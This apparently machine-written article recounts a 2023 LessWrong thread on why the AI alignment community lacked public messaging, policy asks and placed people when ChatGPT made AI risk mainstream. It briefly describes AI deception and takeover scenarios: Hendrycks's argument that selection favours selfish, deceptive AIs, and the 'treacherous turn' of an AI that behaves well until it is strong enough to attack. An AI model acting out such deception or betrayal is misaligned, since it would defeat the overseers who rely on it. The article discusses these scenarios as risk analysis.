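# "Why Was the AI Alignment Community So Unprepared for This Moment?": the 2023 LessWrong question and its answers

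## What the post asked, and the events behind it

In mid-July 2023, Ras1513, a reader of the web forum LessWrong, posted a question there titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* For about two decades, a small number of people, many of them writers on that forum, had argued that advanced AI might kill everyone. Within months of the company OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, newspapers and governments took up the subject. Ras1513 thought the people who finally had an audience seemed never to have planned for one.

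Ras1513, the post's author, had followed LessWrong for at least ten years without posting, and gave this reason: "Top people were on it, and I had nothing valuable to add." The post ends with an apology in case it broke the forum's guidelines. Ras1513's user page shows that it received 123 points, the forum's tally of votes for and against, and 65 comments, many of them from the author. Most LessWrong posts from around 10 July scored below fifty. Some people replied that they had spent years on the sort of work that Ras1513 thought nobody had done.

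### Who the "community" was

Alignment is the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend. The alignment community is the loose network of researchers, forum writers and funders who work on it. Participants in the thread disagreed about who belongs to this community, which affects the answer because someone who counts only LessWrong regulars will find much less preparation than someone who also counts think-tank staff in Washington.

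Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009, and much of the early discussion of AI risk took place there. He had already co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research on alignment for most of its history. MIRI remained the organisation most closely tied to the forum. Ras1513 at first saw LessWrong and MIRI as the centre of the whole alignment effort, and later wrote that the replies had changed that view.

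Two other organisations come up repeatedly. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford that closed in 2024, studied existential risk, which forum writers call "x-risk". This means a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a much younger non-profit directed by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, was responsible for one of the main public events of 2023.

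### From ChatGPT to the UK taskforce

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its earlier language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, had impressed people who followed AI, but almost no one else had noticed them. ChatGPT was free, and anyone could type a question into it.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and early users published conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. The same month Yudkowsky appeared on *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency podcast, and told the hosts that he expected humanity to lose. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too little and declined to sign. In an article for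 *Time* on 29 March he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs (the long computations that produce a model), enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

In April the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million. On 30 May CAIS said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. He was an investor who had just written in the *Financial Times* against a race to "God-like AI". On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, which someone replying to Ras1513 mentioned.

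The whole sequence took less than eight months. The "Overton window" is a political term for the range of policies and opinions that a person can voice in public without being dismissed, and it seems to have moved this fast on few other subjects. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a critical essay in The Gradient, complains that "credulous, breathless coverage" of existential risk had reached the mainstream, and marvels that the *New Yorker* had printed the word "foom" uncritically. Foom is forum slang for an AI improving itself from modest to overwhelming ability within days or weeks. To a critic like this one, the alignment community's message was getting through too well, but many LessWrong readers had the opposite impression.

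### The complaint that was already in the air

Ras1513 opens the post by pointing to a "flurry" of recent posts about how to convince the rest of the world, and links to three of them, all from April 2023. Ras1513 did not claim to have noticed the problem first.

In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a writer who had done academic research on cognitive biases urged the community to work out how to make its case to the public before the next frightening incident. The Bing episode had already made some sceptics more worried, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The writer feared a repeat of the American argument over climate change, in which half the public grew more sceptical while the evidence grew stronger. The writer admitted having no clear idea how to persuade people, and had avoided learning because persuasion "has always seemed dishonest".

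*The social alignment problem* is blunter. It lists nearly everything the community had done to reach the public until about a month before: Rob Miles's explanatory videos, a petition to shut down Bing's chatbot (which forum users voted down "into oblivion"), the *Bankless* interview, the six-month letter, and Yudkowsky's *Time* article with some podcast appearances around it. The writer thought this was little effort by public relations standards, yet it had produced weeks of news. The writer's larger complaint was that the community coordinated poorly. In the writer's view, many people should have read the *Time* article before it was published, and the community had no settled place to discuss strategy. The writer therefore opened a discussion board on Reddit and funded it with $1,000.

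A thousand dollars and a Reddit board, about five months after ChatGPT's release, suggest that the forum had not prepared a strategy for dealing with the public. But both writers were describing what they could see from LessWrong, so their posts are good evidence about the forum and weaker evidence about Oxford, Washington or the AI companies.

### What Ras1513 asked

Ras1513 added the question of why, if persuading the public was now so urgent, the work had not started ten or fifteen years earlier. The epigraph, from the blogger Scott Alexander, suggests a possible answer: "Our epistemic rationality has probably gotten way ahead of our instrumental rationality". Epistemic rationality is skill at forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality is skill at getting what one wants. On this view, the community saw the danger early but was bad at doing anything about it outside its own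 field.

Ras1513 asked why nobody had made "tools and plans" years in advance, to use when the time came. The post compares these to battle plans in the basement of the Pentagon. Military staffs plan for wars they do not expect to fight because planning takes little effort compared with the harm a surprise can do. Ras1513 excluded three things from the complaint: technical research, where in Ras1513's view the community and MIRI had done nearly all the early work; outreach to experts in neighbouring fields, where "great effort was clearly made"; and campaigning before the subject was "culturally relevant", which Ras1513 did not think anyone should have done.

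The author then imagined how the years from about 2010 to 2020 might have gone. People in the community would have trained to speak to the media and written accessible material for every level of education and every medium (the author adds in a footnote that "we still cannot manage" this). They would also have written replies to each common objection and predictable headline, paid for policy advocates and built up political contacts. The community would have had slogans, buttons, bumper stickers, art and "slam dunk tweets".

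In the most ambitious item, Ras1513 wrote that twenty years is long enough to educate a generation and place its members in key policy positions "like sleeper cell agents", and that this would probably have been much easier than training good alignment researchers. A footnote cites the Federalist Society, which conservative and libertarian law students founded in 1982 and which grew into a network that supplied Republican presidents with judges. The society is a precedent for such a long-term effort, but an odd one for a secret effort, because it recruited openly through student chapters and public debates.

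This part of the post is hard to reconcile with the exclusions. Draft replies to journalists can be kept until the subject becomes topical, but somebody has to recruit a generation of officials, pay for fellowships and keep them interested through the years when nobody else cares. That means running a political programme well before the moment arrives. Ras1513 was asking for two things that take very different amounts of effort, and a good reason for lacking the officials may not excuse lacking the draft replies. The post's dates are also generous, since LessWrong did not exist fifteen years earlier.

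In a later reply, Ras1513 suggested more concretely that MIRI could have set up and funded a think tank in Washington so that it would be ready to act when the time came. In 2023 the think tank's staff could have pushed to regulate all training runs, or the production of graphics cards, the chips on which companies train AI. Ras1513 granted that neither measure would remove the danger but thought that either would buy time. Ras1513 guessed that MIRI had not done this because politics did not look like a place to gain leverage before 2022, and because MIRI lacked the money or preferred to spend it on research.

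### The premise about large companies

Much of Ras1513's argument rests on a premise, posed as a rhetorical question, that everyone had "pretty much always" known powerful AI would come from one or a few giant companies or research labs. Ras1513 reasoned that the politics was therefore foreseeable too, since people already understood how such companies behave. Ras1513 lists commercial incentives, moats (advantages that keep competitors out), regulatory capture (an industry coming to steer its own regulator), the difficulty of international agreement, and "mundane utility", the everyday usefulness that makes a product hard to give up.

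The post does not explain why the premise matters so much, but readers can infer the reasoning. A large company has a known address, customers, shareholders and a government above it. Legislators can license and inspect it, and they respond to voters, so public opinion is one of the few ways outsiders can influence it. If a lone programmer's AI rapidly improved itself to superintelligence in a basement over a weekend, there would be nobody to regulate and no time for a debate. People who expected this scenario would have had little reason to prepare a public campaign, and commenters told Ras1513 that people did expect it in the early 2000s.

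Another commenter liked the spirit of the post but objected to its "massive hindsight bias", the tendency to judge an outcome as having been predictable once it is known. Ras1513 replied that the words "obvious in retrospect" were meant to acknowledge this. The commenter advised saying so at the top so that readers would not mistake the question for an attack. Ras1513 then added an edit saying that this was a genuine question about why something so obvious now had not been clear then, and "not an attempt to cast blame". Given that edit, a reply that explains what people believed in 2012 answers the question, even if those beliefs turned out to be wrong.

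### Three meanings of "unprepared"

"Unprepared" can mean lacking at least three different things, and commenters often addressed one when Ras1513 had asked about another.

"Unprepared" can mean that the community had no public messaging: no plain explanations for outsiders, no practised speakers, and no prepared replies to common objections. Most items on the wish list concern public messaging.

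It can mean that there were no policy proposals specific enough for a minister or a member of Congress to act on. The original post asks for advocates, contacts and resources but doesn't name any policy for the advocates to promote. The ideas about training runs and graphics cards came only in the replies.

"Unprepared" can also mean that government, think tanks and the press had no one who understood the argument and whom others would listen to.

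The events of 2023 show how easily messaging, policy proposals and people in position to act can exist without one another. The CAIS statement was messaging without a proposal, which helps to explain how the heads of rival companies could all sign it. Yudkowsky's *Time* article made a drastic proposal, but no government was ready to take it up. The same distinctions apply to the evidence about earlier years. A popular video channel from 2017 shows that somebody was working on messaging, but not whether anyone had drafted a law. Even if twenty sympathetic officials had been in position in Washington, they could still have had nothing in particular to ask for.

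## First-hand accounts of what had been prepared

Several people answered Ras1513 by describing their own work, among them the director of CAIS, the organiser of a volunteer website, a researcher at FHI, a policy worker in Washington and a scientist at Google DeepMind. People who had done preparatory work had more reason to reply, so these accounts show that some preparation took place but not how common it was. The respondents were also looking back from July 2023, and some were defending their own choices.

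### The paper that waited for GPT-4

The user Dan H, whose profile links to Dan Hendrycks's personal website, wrote that by 2022 he could see "a huge flood of interest" coming. He gave two reasons. He had long believed that Google would start to fear for its search engine once models scored high enough on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that Hendrycks had helped to create, and he expected them to reach that score in 2023. He had also noticed at a rich person's party, some time before ChatGPT, that well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI.

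Hendrycks therefore did much less technical work in 2022 and wrote documents to orient newcomers. The first, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, was for machine-learning researchers and dealt with how their work might raise or lower existential risk. It came out in June 2022, which he later thought was about a year too early.

That summer and autumn, Hendrycks wrote *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* for lay readers. It describes companies and armed forces competing and keeping whichever AI systems help them win. In this scenario, the systems that survive over time are likely to be selfish and deceptive, and people lose control without any single dramatic event. Hendrycks held the finished paper back for months so that he could publish it once GPT-4 was out.

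Over the following winter he began *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, drawing partly on entries to a writing competition he and colleagues had run in 2022. He had a usable draft in April 2023 but decided to restructure and lengthen it. After the party and a conversation with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, he was also writing a textbook, *An Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He complained that the only way to become an expert on existential risk from AI was to live in Berkeley, a claim another commenter thought too strong. He wanted the book to give generalists a sound grasp of the subject, and he promised the first sections within weeks. The book has since been published. According to a wiki entry titled *Dan Hendrycks*, anyone can download it, and CAIS has offered an online course.

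The publication dates support much of this account. The natural selection paper came out two weeks after GPT-4, and the overview in June 2023. Outsiders can't check what Hendrycks expected in 2022, but the rest of his account is easier to believe because he volunteered that CAIS had started its newsletter only in 2023, "so we can't claim prescience for that". The *AI Safety Newsletter* had reached issue 86 by November 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

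Still, only the document for specialists, out of these four, was public on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hendrycks saw the change coming perhaps a year ahead, early enough to have material ready within months of it, but Ras1513 had asked about ten or fifteen years.

In a parenthesis in the comment, Hendrycks wrote that the natural selection story "apparently" polls much better than stories about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. A reader asked whether he meant literal polling, and what the numbers and the audience were, but Hendrycks does not appear to have answered. That is unfortunate, because the remark is the thread's best sign that anyone had tested which explanations persuade which people. Ras1513 thought nobody had built tools of that sort, and would have found the remark very useful if anyone could have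 checked it.

### Volunteers and a late book

Another commenter had spent two and a half years organising the volunteers who built AI Safety Info, a website that answers common questions about existential risk from AI. This was almost certainly the user plex, who elsewhere lists the site and a map of AI safety organisations among projects worked on "self-funded for quite a few years". *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, the post that announced the map, thanks plex for getting it off the ground and credits Nonlinear, a non-profit, with funding it through a bounty.

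AI Safety Info is close to what Ras1513 wanted when asking for a reply to every "normie" argument. Rob Miles, who makes the explanatory videos, started it, and paid editors later spent three months at a time improving the answers. The work began nearly two years before ChatGPT, but it went slowly and was still unfinished when journalists became interested. When the team announced a soft launch in autumn 2023, the site had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft, and the team was still asking forum readers for feedback before a full launch.

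The organiser wrote that the movement as a whole had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep", partly because it had few people who do things compared with people who think about them. This admission carries more weight than the same complaint from a bystander, because the organiser had worked on preparation and had an interest in saying otherwise.

Another commenter had been writing a non-technical book on AI safety since June 2022, hoped to publish it in October 2023, and regretted not starting earlier. The commenter thought a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years before on five to ten accessible books about AI, biological risks and similar subjects. Campaigners could then have handed out the books and borrowed from them for other material. The figure is a guess, but it suggests that part of Ras1513's wish list would have been cheap.

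### One day a week at Oxford

The FHI researcher's reply covers an earlier period and is mostly about things that did not happen. The researcher mentioned organising the Human-aligned AI Summer School, the rationality camp ESPR and an experiment by a group called Epistea, all while working at FHI. Jan Kulveit, a research fellow there, ran projects with those names, so he very probably wrote the reply.

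Kulveit recalled that in about 2019, people at FHI discussed the growing hostility between two research communities. "AI ethics" researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, while "AI safety" researchers worry about what more powerful systems might do. Kulveit thought their concerns were compatible, but loud people on each side were dismissing the other. He guessed there was a decent chance that the quarrel would escalate sharply once worries about AI went mainstream, with some academics opposing arguments about AI risk in the name of ethics.

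His proposal was modest. FHI could help people from each camp attend the other's conferences, and researchers could write papers explaining one side's concerns in the other side's language. When somebody asked who had time to work on it, the answer was "no one".

Other people did find time for some of this work. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, published an article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI, and several similar articles followed over the next two years. So "no one" refers to a shortage of people at FHI, not in the whole field. The articles did not prevent the quarrel, so there is some doubt about how much Kulveit's plan would have achieved with a full staff.

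A second FHI project, called "robust communication", came even closer to what Ras1513 wanted. A few people tried to design a system for testing whether public messages about existential risk and other sensitive topics were reliably good. They also hoped to develop simple pictures of future problems that would fit inside the Overton window. The project "went nowhere" for lack of people. Kulveit wrote that FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation, but that each actually got about 0.2 of a full-time post, or one day a week, from someone junior.

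Kulveit did not regret how FHI had spent its time. Among the senior staff, the philosopher Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk for general readers. Even with hindsight, Kulveit considered this clearly more valuable than peacemaking. He argued that if some people in the room at the UN Security Council's meeting on AI had "somewhat sane models" of the danger, it was partly because a number of people at the UN had read Ord. He did not name any of these readers, and ChatGPT was an obvious, more immediate cause of the meeting. Kulveit, who was among the junior staff, was already busy with technical research, the summer school and several other programmes, and he thought all of these were more promising than trying to prevent a flame war.

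In *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, Kulveit also says that governments were much easier to influence during the covid pandemic than he had expected. "With better preparation and larger resources", he thought, advisers could have brought about ten times as many sensible decisions. If he is right about the pandemic, that counts against the view that FHI lost little by leaving its communication plans unstaffed.

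In another exchange, Kulveit argued that discussing strategy in public probably does more harm than good, because good strategy can involve "infohazards", true information that does damage when it spreads, and bad strategy causes confusion. A forum user called this a very strong claim and offered published counterexamples. Kulveit replied that a private process can still produce good public results. His view would help explain why a LessWrong reader saw so little of FHI's planning, but when planning is private, outsiders can't tell whether it happened at all. His reply to Ras1513 is persuasive partly because it reports so many failures, which someone trying to impress a forum would have little reason to invent.

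### A hundred people with ordinary jobs

Ras1513 had imagined sympathisers in key policy positions. One commenter replied that people worried about existential risk had begun choosing to work in Washington around 2015, with support from funders. Viewing this from outside, the commenter thought they seemed to have done little planning to exploit a sudden shift in the Overton window. Ras1513 then asked whether they were organised, having seen Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggest that nobody was working behind the scenes.

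A policy worker who had been in Washington for about a year and a half replied that they knew 10 to 20 people fairly well who worked on AI policy full time or did their jobs mainly because they wanted better AI policy. The worker had met perhaps 100 more once or twice. Most had been doing this work since before 2022. They had "fairly normal-seeming" jobs in think tanks and government, and they had meetup groups, but few spent much time on LessWrong. The worker knew of no secret missions and no powerful group coordinating them. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz may therefore have been right that nobody was secretly directing things, even though a fair number of people already had jobs in policy.

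Ras1513 asked whether any realistic policies were circulating, such as regulating the production of graphics cards, and whether any of them would help to prevent extinction. The worker found this hard to answer because most people in Washington did not share the assumptions of Yudkowsky and LessWrong. The worker estimated that they tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5 to 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent or more on the forum. Someone who puts it at 2 per cent expects humanity to survive and so cares a good deal about whether a law does any good in that future, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent or more may see the same law as a distraction.

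The worker did point to a success in chip policy. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 funded factories in the United States, and that October the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The worker said China's supply had to be limited before American regulators could have more say over how anyone makes and uses AI.

Both measures came before ChatGPT, so if people from the alignment community helped bring them about, they did so without a public campaign. But the government justified the export controls by China's military use of the chips, and the worker did not say who had contributed what. The worker also declined to name anyone, unsure who would want to be mentioned on LessWrong, so the head count is one person's impression of a social circle. The worker had arrived only around the start of 2022, so the claim that most of the others were there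 earlier must come from what those people said.

Having people in think tanks and agencies also doesn't guarantee that anyone is talking to legislators. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss some 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held on the subject with congressional staff in May and June 2023. One advocate could get that many meetings in two months, so staff were willing to discuss AI risk by then. But the meetings were part of the scramble after ChatGPT, so they don't count as preparation for it.

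### Advice from inside a laboratory

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and the creator of the Alignment Newsletter, had expected for at least a couple of years that alignment would go mainstream and that the quality of discussion would then fall. He planned to stay out of the public argument when that happened. He saw no good way to improve it himself, because he thought Yudkowsky was more persuasive and his own views were less likely to catch on. He decided instead to have detailed conversations with individuals and small groups and, above all, to advise people who make important decisions or to make such decisions himself. This was a major reason he joined an industry lab.

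Shah thought the plan had worked fairly well, but warned Ras1513 that "you're not going to see much evidence of that publicly", which makes his account hard to check. His user page lists work by DeepMind's safety team as recent as July 2026, including a roadmap for keeping AI systems under control, so he evidently stayed and the team has produced research. Only a few colleagues could say whether his advice ever changed a decision at Google. He took a similar view in a much later exchange, telling two other forum users to give up trying to make the AI safety community's public discourse "non-insane" and to do things that "have a shot at working", though he still thought other kinds of public writing worthwhile.

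Shah's one regret was that the community did not have more "huge asks" ready, as he would have wanted if he had really expected such a sudden change. In lobbying, an ask is a specific thing one wants an official to do. Shah had assumed, without quite noticing it, that the community's demands would grow gradually as more people came round. Hendrycks had explanatory texts, and the Washington worker knew a great many people, but nobody who replied described a policy drafted in advance in case a minister asked for one.

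### Were there simply too few people?

Shah was adding to another commenter's argument, which is the best defence of the community in the thread. The alignment community was tiny until 2022, the commenter wrote, and the few people with a talent for public work were already doing it. Miles had run his YouTube channel since 2017, and Piper had written for Vox since 2018. Shah had finished a doctorate, written his newsletter and joined DeepMind. Jason Matheny had helped to lead the group that wrote the US government's 2016 strategic plan for AI research, and later founded CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The alternative to relying on them was to have technical researchers with "no particular talent at talking to people" write a media plan, which would have gone out of date every couple of years as the arguments and policies changed. Ras1513 agreed at once that diverting qualified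 researchers made no sense.

Kulveit gave the same explanation from inside FHI, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a March 2023 essay, supports it independently. Its author had assumed from a distance that a well-funded movement had plenty of people on the problem, but learned after getting closer that far fewer were working on it than outsiders think. The essay is about technical research, which nearly everyone in the community ranked first. A shortage of people even there helps explain why outreach got one day a week.

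Numbers were only part of the difficulty. One of the first people to go to Washington to work on AI policy, in 2018, later described failing there because they lacked social skills. Hendrycks began writing his overview himself after he found that contests did not get the community to produce good material. Both cases suggest that the community was short of people who both understood the argument and could explain it to strangers.

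But the defence only compares the jobs people held with other jobs they might have held, and leaves out the option of hiring someone new. Press officers need not come from alignment research, and the would-be donor's $1 million for books would have gone to writers. Even in July 2023, two months after its statement made news around the world, CAIS was short of funds and trying to raise money for a writer. Money for this kind of work, or interest in paying for it, seems to have been at least as scarce as people to do it.

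The defence also fits some of the missing items much better than others. Building a network of officials takes many people's careers, and a community of a few hundred could reasonably decline to try. But a short list of demands for governments would have taken a handful of informed people a few weeks, plus some upkeep. Shah, who was well placed to help write one, said that he had expected things to move gradually, not that he had been too busy.

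### Ras1513's new map

The replies changed the questioner's mind on two points. Ras1513 wrote to the FHI researcher that LessWrong "was not actually the epicenter", and that significant efforts elsewhere "didn't necessarily circle back" to it. Ras1513 also learned that very few people had had the time and ability to do such work. The news from Washington seemed encouraging to Ras1513, who wished more people on the forum knew of it because it might give them some hope.

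The first of these conclusions is well supported. Several people in different places described work that someone who had read the forum for ten years had not known about, and whether they judged their own success correctly hardly affects this conclusion. The encouragement needs more caution because it depends on how much the work achieved, and the evidence for that in the thread comes mainly from the people who did the work.

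Ras1513 also noticed that Hendrycks and the AI Safety Info organiser had both said, in effect, "I have been doing that", but that their projects did not seem widely known or supported on LessWrong. Ras1513 wrote that perhaps "I have a bad map of the AI Alignment/Safety community". The organiser replied that many people had a bad map, which was the reason for building an actual map of the community.

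## Beliefs and norms that discouraged public preparation

A shortage of people explains why public work went slowly, but some replies to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* also said that many people in the community had for years thought such work would be useless or even harmful. People can easily supply reasons like that in hindsight, but this community wrote so much down that readers can compare most of these explanations with documents from before 2023.

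### An inventor in a basement

Ras1513 had assumed that everyone expected powerful AI to come from a few giant companies. A commenter disagreed, saying that in the early 2000s people commonly thought insight mattered far more than resources, and that the usual scenario was "some bright guy building AI in his basement". Another commenter thought this idea had lasted until a few years before 2023 and compared it to Yudkowsky's "seed AI", a modest program that becomes powerful by repeatedly improving itself.

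A government would have nobody to inspect with an inventor like that, and if the program then rapidly made itself far more intelligent, there would be no years of chatbots, newspaper stories and hearings in which a media plan would be useful. Only working out how to make the program safe before anyone switched it on would help. Ras1513 had not known about this belief, and conceded at once that focusing on public policy made no sense "if basement guy is the primary actor".

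Yudkowsky (2008) made much the same argument in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one person refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, so it requires decades of building a movement and winning politically. A local strategy needs only one capable, well-funded group. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were more likely than not. If they happened, the first AI to pass some threshold would determine the outcome for everyone, and one group could save the world by building that AI correctly. A hundred million dollars would be hard to raise, he wrote, but "vastly easier" than a global political change. He advised people not to attempt a majoritarian strategy unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to it.

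So this explanation existed before 2023, though the commenters simplified it, since a project with a hundred million dollars is much larger than a man in a basement. Yudkowsky's point was that one group could do the job without anyone else's agreement. A commenter on *What just happened: a retrospective of AI alignment* recalls that MIRI planned for years to be that group, with a small team building a self-improving AI.

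In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky allowed for slower AI progress but did not prepare for it. If no sharp jumps came, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a majoritarian strategy, and a law making researchers report publicly how they keep their AIs friendly might help. He argued that the technical work would be useful in either case. But he had just said that political movements take decades, so anyone who waits for evidence against foom before starting one will start it decades late, and writing technical papers does not build contacts in Congress.

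Other people disputed foom from the beginning. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued against it in a long debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published as a book. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, although he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Christiano expected the world's output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In that case AI would transform the economy, and presumably politics, well before the most dangerous systems existed. Yudkowsky had not changed his view much by late 2021, when he told Christiano that he expected ordinary growth of about 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died.

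One commenter agreed that most people worried about advanced AI had at first worried about foom, but was less sure that this was still true in recent years. The commenter thought foom "might have played a role" without being the central factor. The dates favour that view. By 2018, people who rejected foom could read a detailed argument implying years of visible and disruptive AI, yet most of them did not prepare a public case either. Foom explains MIRI's early neglect of politics well, but explains much less of what the rest of the community left undone between 2018 and 2022.

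### Two or three years of warning

Ras1513 raised a similar point about dates, asking whether there wouldn't still have been "something like 2-3 years" even if nobody could have known before the GPT models that AI would reach the public early. Ras1513 suggested that everyone may have failed to learn enough from GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-3 followed in mid-2020, about two and a half years before ChatGPT.

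A commenter replied that people who followed AI had noticed these models but the public hardly knew of them, and that nobody could tell when, or whether, ordinary people would start to care. The first point does not answer the complaint, since Ras1513 wanted drafts ready in advance, and writing them did not require public interest. The second is stronger, but people buy fire insurance without knowing whether their house will burn. A fair chance of a sudden burst of interest would have justified some low-effort preparation, and both Shah and Hendrycks thought the chance was better than fair.

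Another participant had mostly ignored transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, because they believed real AI would need a recurrent network, which feeds its own results back into itself. They changed their mind when GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few examples and wrote passable computer code, which they had thought close to impossible. GPT-3 also arrived during the first months of the covid pandemic, when people were distracted. The participant concluded that the failure might be "more epistemic rather than instrumental", which reverses the epigraph Ras1513 had chosen. On this account, the community was slow to form accurate beliefs as well as to act on them, at least about how soon the public would take an interest.

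People who, like Shah, expected opinion to shift gradually thought they could write a media plan later. One commenter recalled no discussion of a sudden shift in the Overton window, and guessed that people had expected "significant preparation time" once the subject began to matter. Those who expected an overnight takeoff also saw little reason to prepare, because they thought a media plan would never be useful. Few people in either group seem to have planned for a public that became interested within weeks while the most dangerous systems were still years away.

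Someone quoted a friend, a "superforecaster" (a person with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments), as saying that rationalists "don't actually do scenario analysis". Scenario analysis means writing down several quite different futures and asking what each would require. It suits cases like this one because a planner can spend a week preparing for sudden public interest without believing it is the most likely outcome.

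### Plans that go stale

The commenter who defended the community by pointing to its size also argued that preparing early would have been wasteful, because a media plan "would go stale every couple of years". For fifteen years, the commenter added, the economy, health care and other subjects had been orders of magnitude more prominent in people's minds, with no sign that this would change so abruptly.

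To illustrate, if "every couple of years" means every two, a team that wrote its first plan in 2010 would have rewritten it six times by 2022 and used only the last version. If each version took two people a month, all seven would have taken only 14 months of one person's work, spread over thirteen years. Military staffs, the comparison Ras1513 chose, accept a much higher ratio of unused plans to used ones.

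The objection is also weaker for some kinds of preparation than for others. A reply to a headline about a particular chess program goes out of date quickly, as does a bill that defines dangerous AI by the hardware of its day. But a speaker who has learned to handle a hostile interview, or an acquaintance in a ministry, is still useful ten years later. A team that waited for GPT-3 in 2020 would also have needed only one rewrite instead of six. The risk of plans going out of date is therefore a poor reason for having nothing ready in 2022, though it is a decent reason for not having started in 2010.

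The commenter who accused the post of hindsight bias also objected more broadly that "we ended up in one possible world", and that the community might have prepared for many others that never came about. Ras1513's edit to the post answers the charge of unfairness but doesn't solve the problem of choosing what to prepare for. A planner in 2012 could have imagined a secret military project, a stock-market crash caused by trading programs, or no progress at all for forty years. Some items on Ras1513's list would have been useful in several of these futures, such as a clear explanation of the danger for people who know nothing about computers, which helps no matter why the public starts asking. A campaign to regulate graphics cards would be useful only if AI turned out to depend on them, and people who expected a lone inventor to build AI had little reason to expect that.

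### Nothing to tell people

Another commenter thought a more basic problem than timing was that nobody had a good plan for dealing with AI risk. Convincing people of a danger achieves little unless they then do something useful, the commenter argued, and without a plan to share, "any communication is going to be hard and feel bad".

Many people held this view before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* says there is no visible way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak systems, and criticizes the lack of any plan for survival. Someone who believed that could reasonably doubt that a press officer would have anything useful to request.

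Ras1513 replied that lacking a complete solution is different from having nothing useful to do, and asked whether the community saw no value in the extra time that limits on training runs or chips might provide. The commenter answered that humanity dying a year or two later would still be a bad outcome, and that it would be hard to persuade anyone to support it. The commenter added that people had already tried one ambitious plan, OpenAI, and it had sped up AI.

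The value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. Another participant recalled that MIRI began to suspect, probably in the 2010s, that it could not solve alignment in time, and started talking about slowing AI down so that the theory could catch up. If so, the people closest to the technical problem were among those who wanted a delay, and they already had a use for it.

The OpenAI example is well supported, and it is real evidence that raising the alarm can backfire. *Book Review*, a forum review of a book on persuasion, notes that as the idea of transformative AI spread, it caught the attention of rich and powerful people, some of whom founded OpenAI. *What just happened?*, a later retrospective, argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies push towards more powerful AI "under the banner of safety". But OpenAI's founders were investors and technologists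 who could build what they had heard about, which a voter or a junior minister can't do. The example is therefore mainly an argument against persuading a small technical elite, which the community did a good deal of. It is a much weaker argument against the public outreach that the community avoided.

The community had also considered strategy. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an early LessWrong series, lists awareness of safety concerns as one option, alongside forming a team to build friendly AI. Dafoe (2017) called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" at a conference of effective altruists in Boston, and said that designing and enacting a global AI policy would take much work. Effective altruists try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Both documents weaken Ras1513's guess that politics did not look important before 2022. But Dafoe was asking for research, and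 ChatGPT came out five years after his talk. Somebody could have turned part of that research into a short list of requests by then.

### Distrust of mass persuasion

Several replies described active disapproval of public campaigning. One commenter wrote that people around MIRI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills, had resisted any "marketing push" to persuade large numbers of people. As a rough caricature, the commenter suggested that they feared a mass movement that would be hard to steer and whose members could not argue in the forum's careful style. The critic of communicating without a plan likewise said that MIRI and CFAR thought politics was hostile to clear thinking, which they considered essential to solving the problem.

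The organiser of AI Safety Info, who had felt the effects of these norms, wrote that the community's thinkers had "very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach. Kulveit guessed that in 2019 most LessWrong users would have called Ord's contact with the UN a waste of time.

The most extreme commenter called every additional person in the AI safety community "a liability", and considered clever, rich or powerful newcomers the worst because they could do the most damage, on purpose or by accident. The commenter feared that about 30 million Americans might suddenly see AI as the most important thing in the world, and that more than 30,000 of them would probably be "too unpredictable". The commenter did not explain where this figure of one in a thousand came from. The same argument would also count against nearly every mass movement in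 history, including successful ones. Even so, OpenAI is some evidence for the worry about powerful converts.

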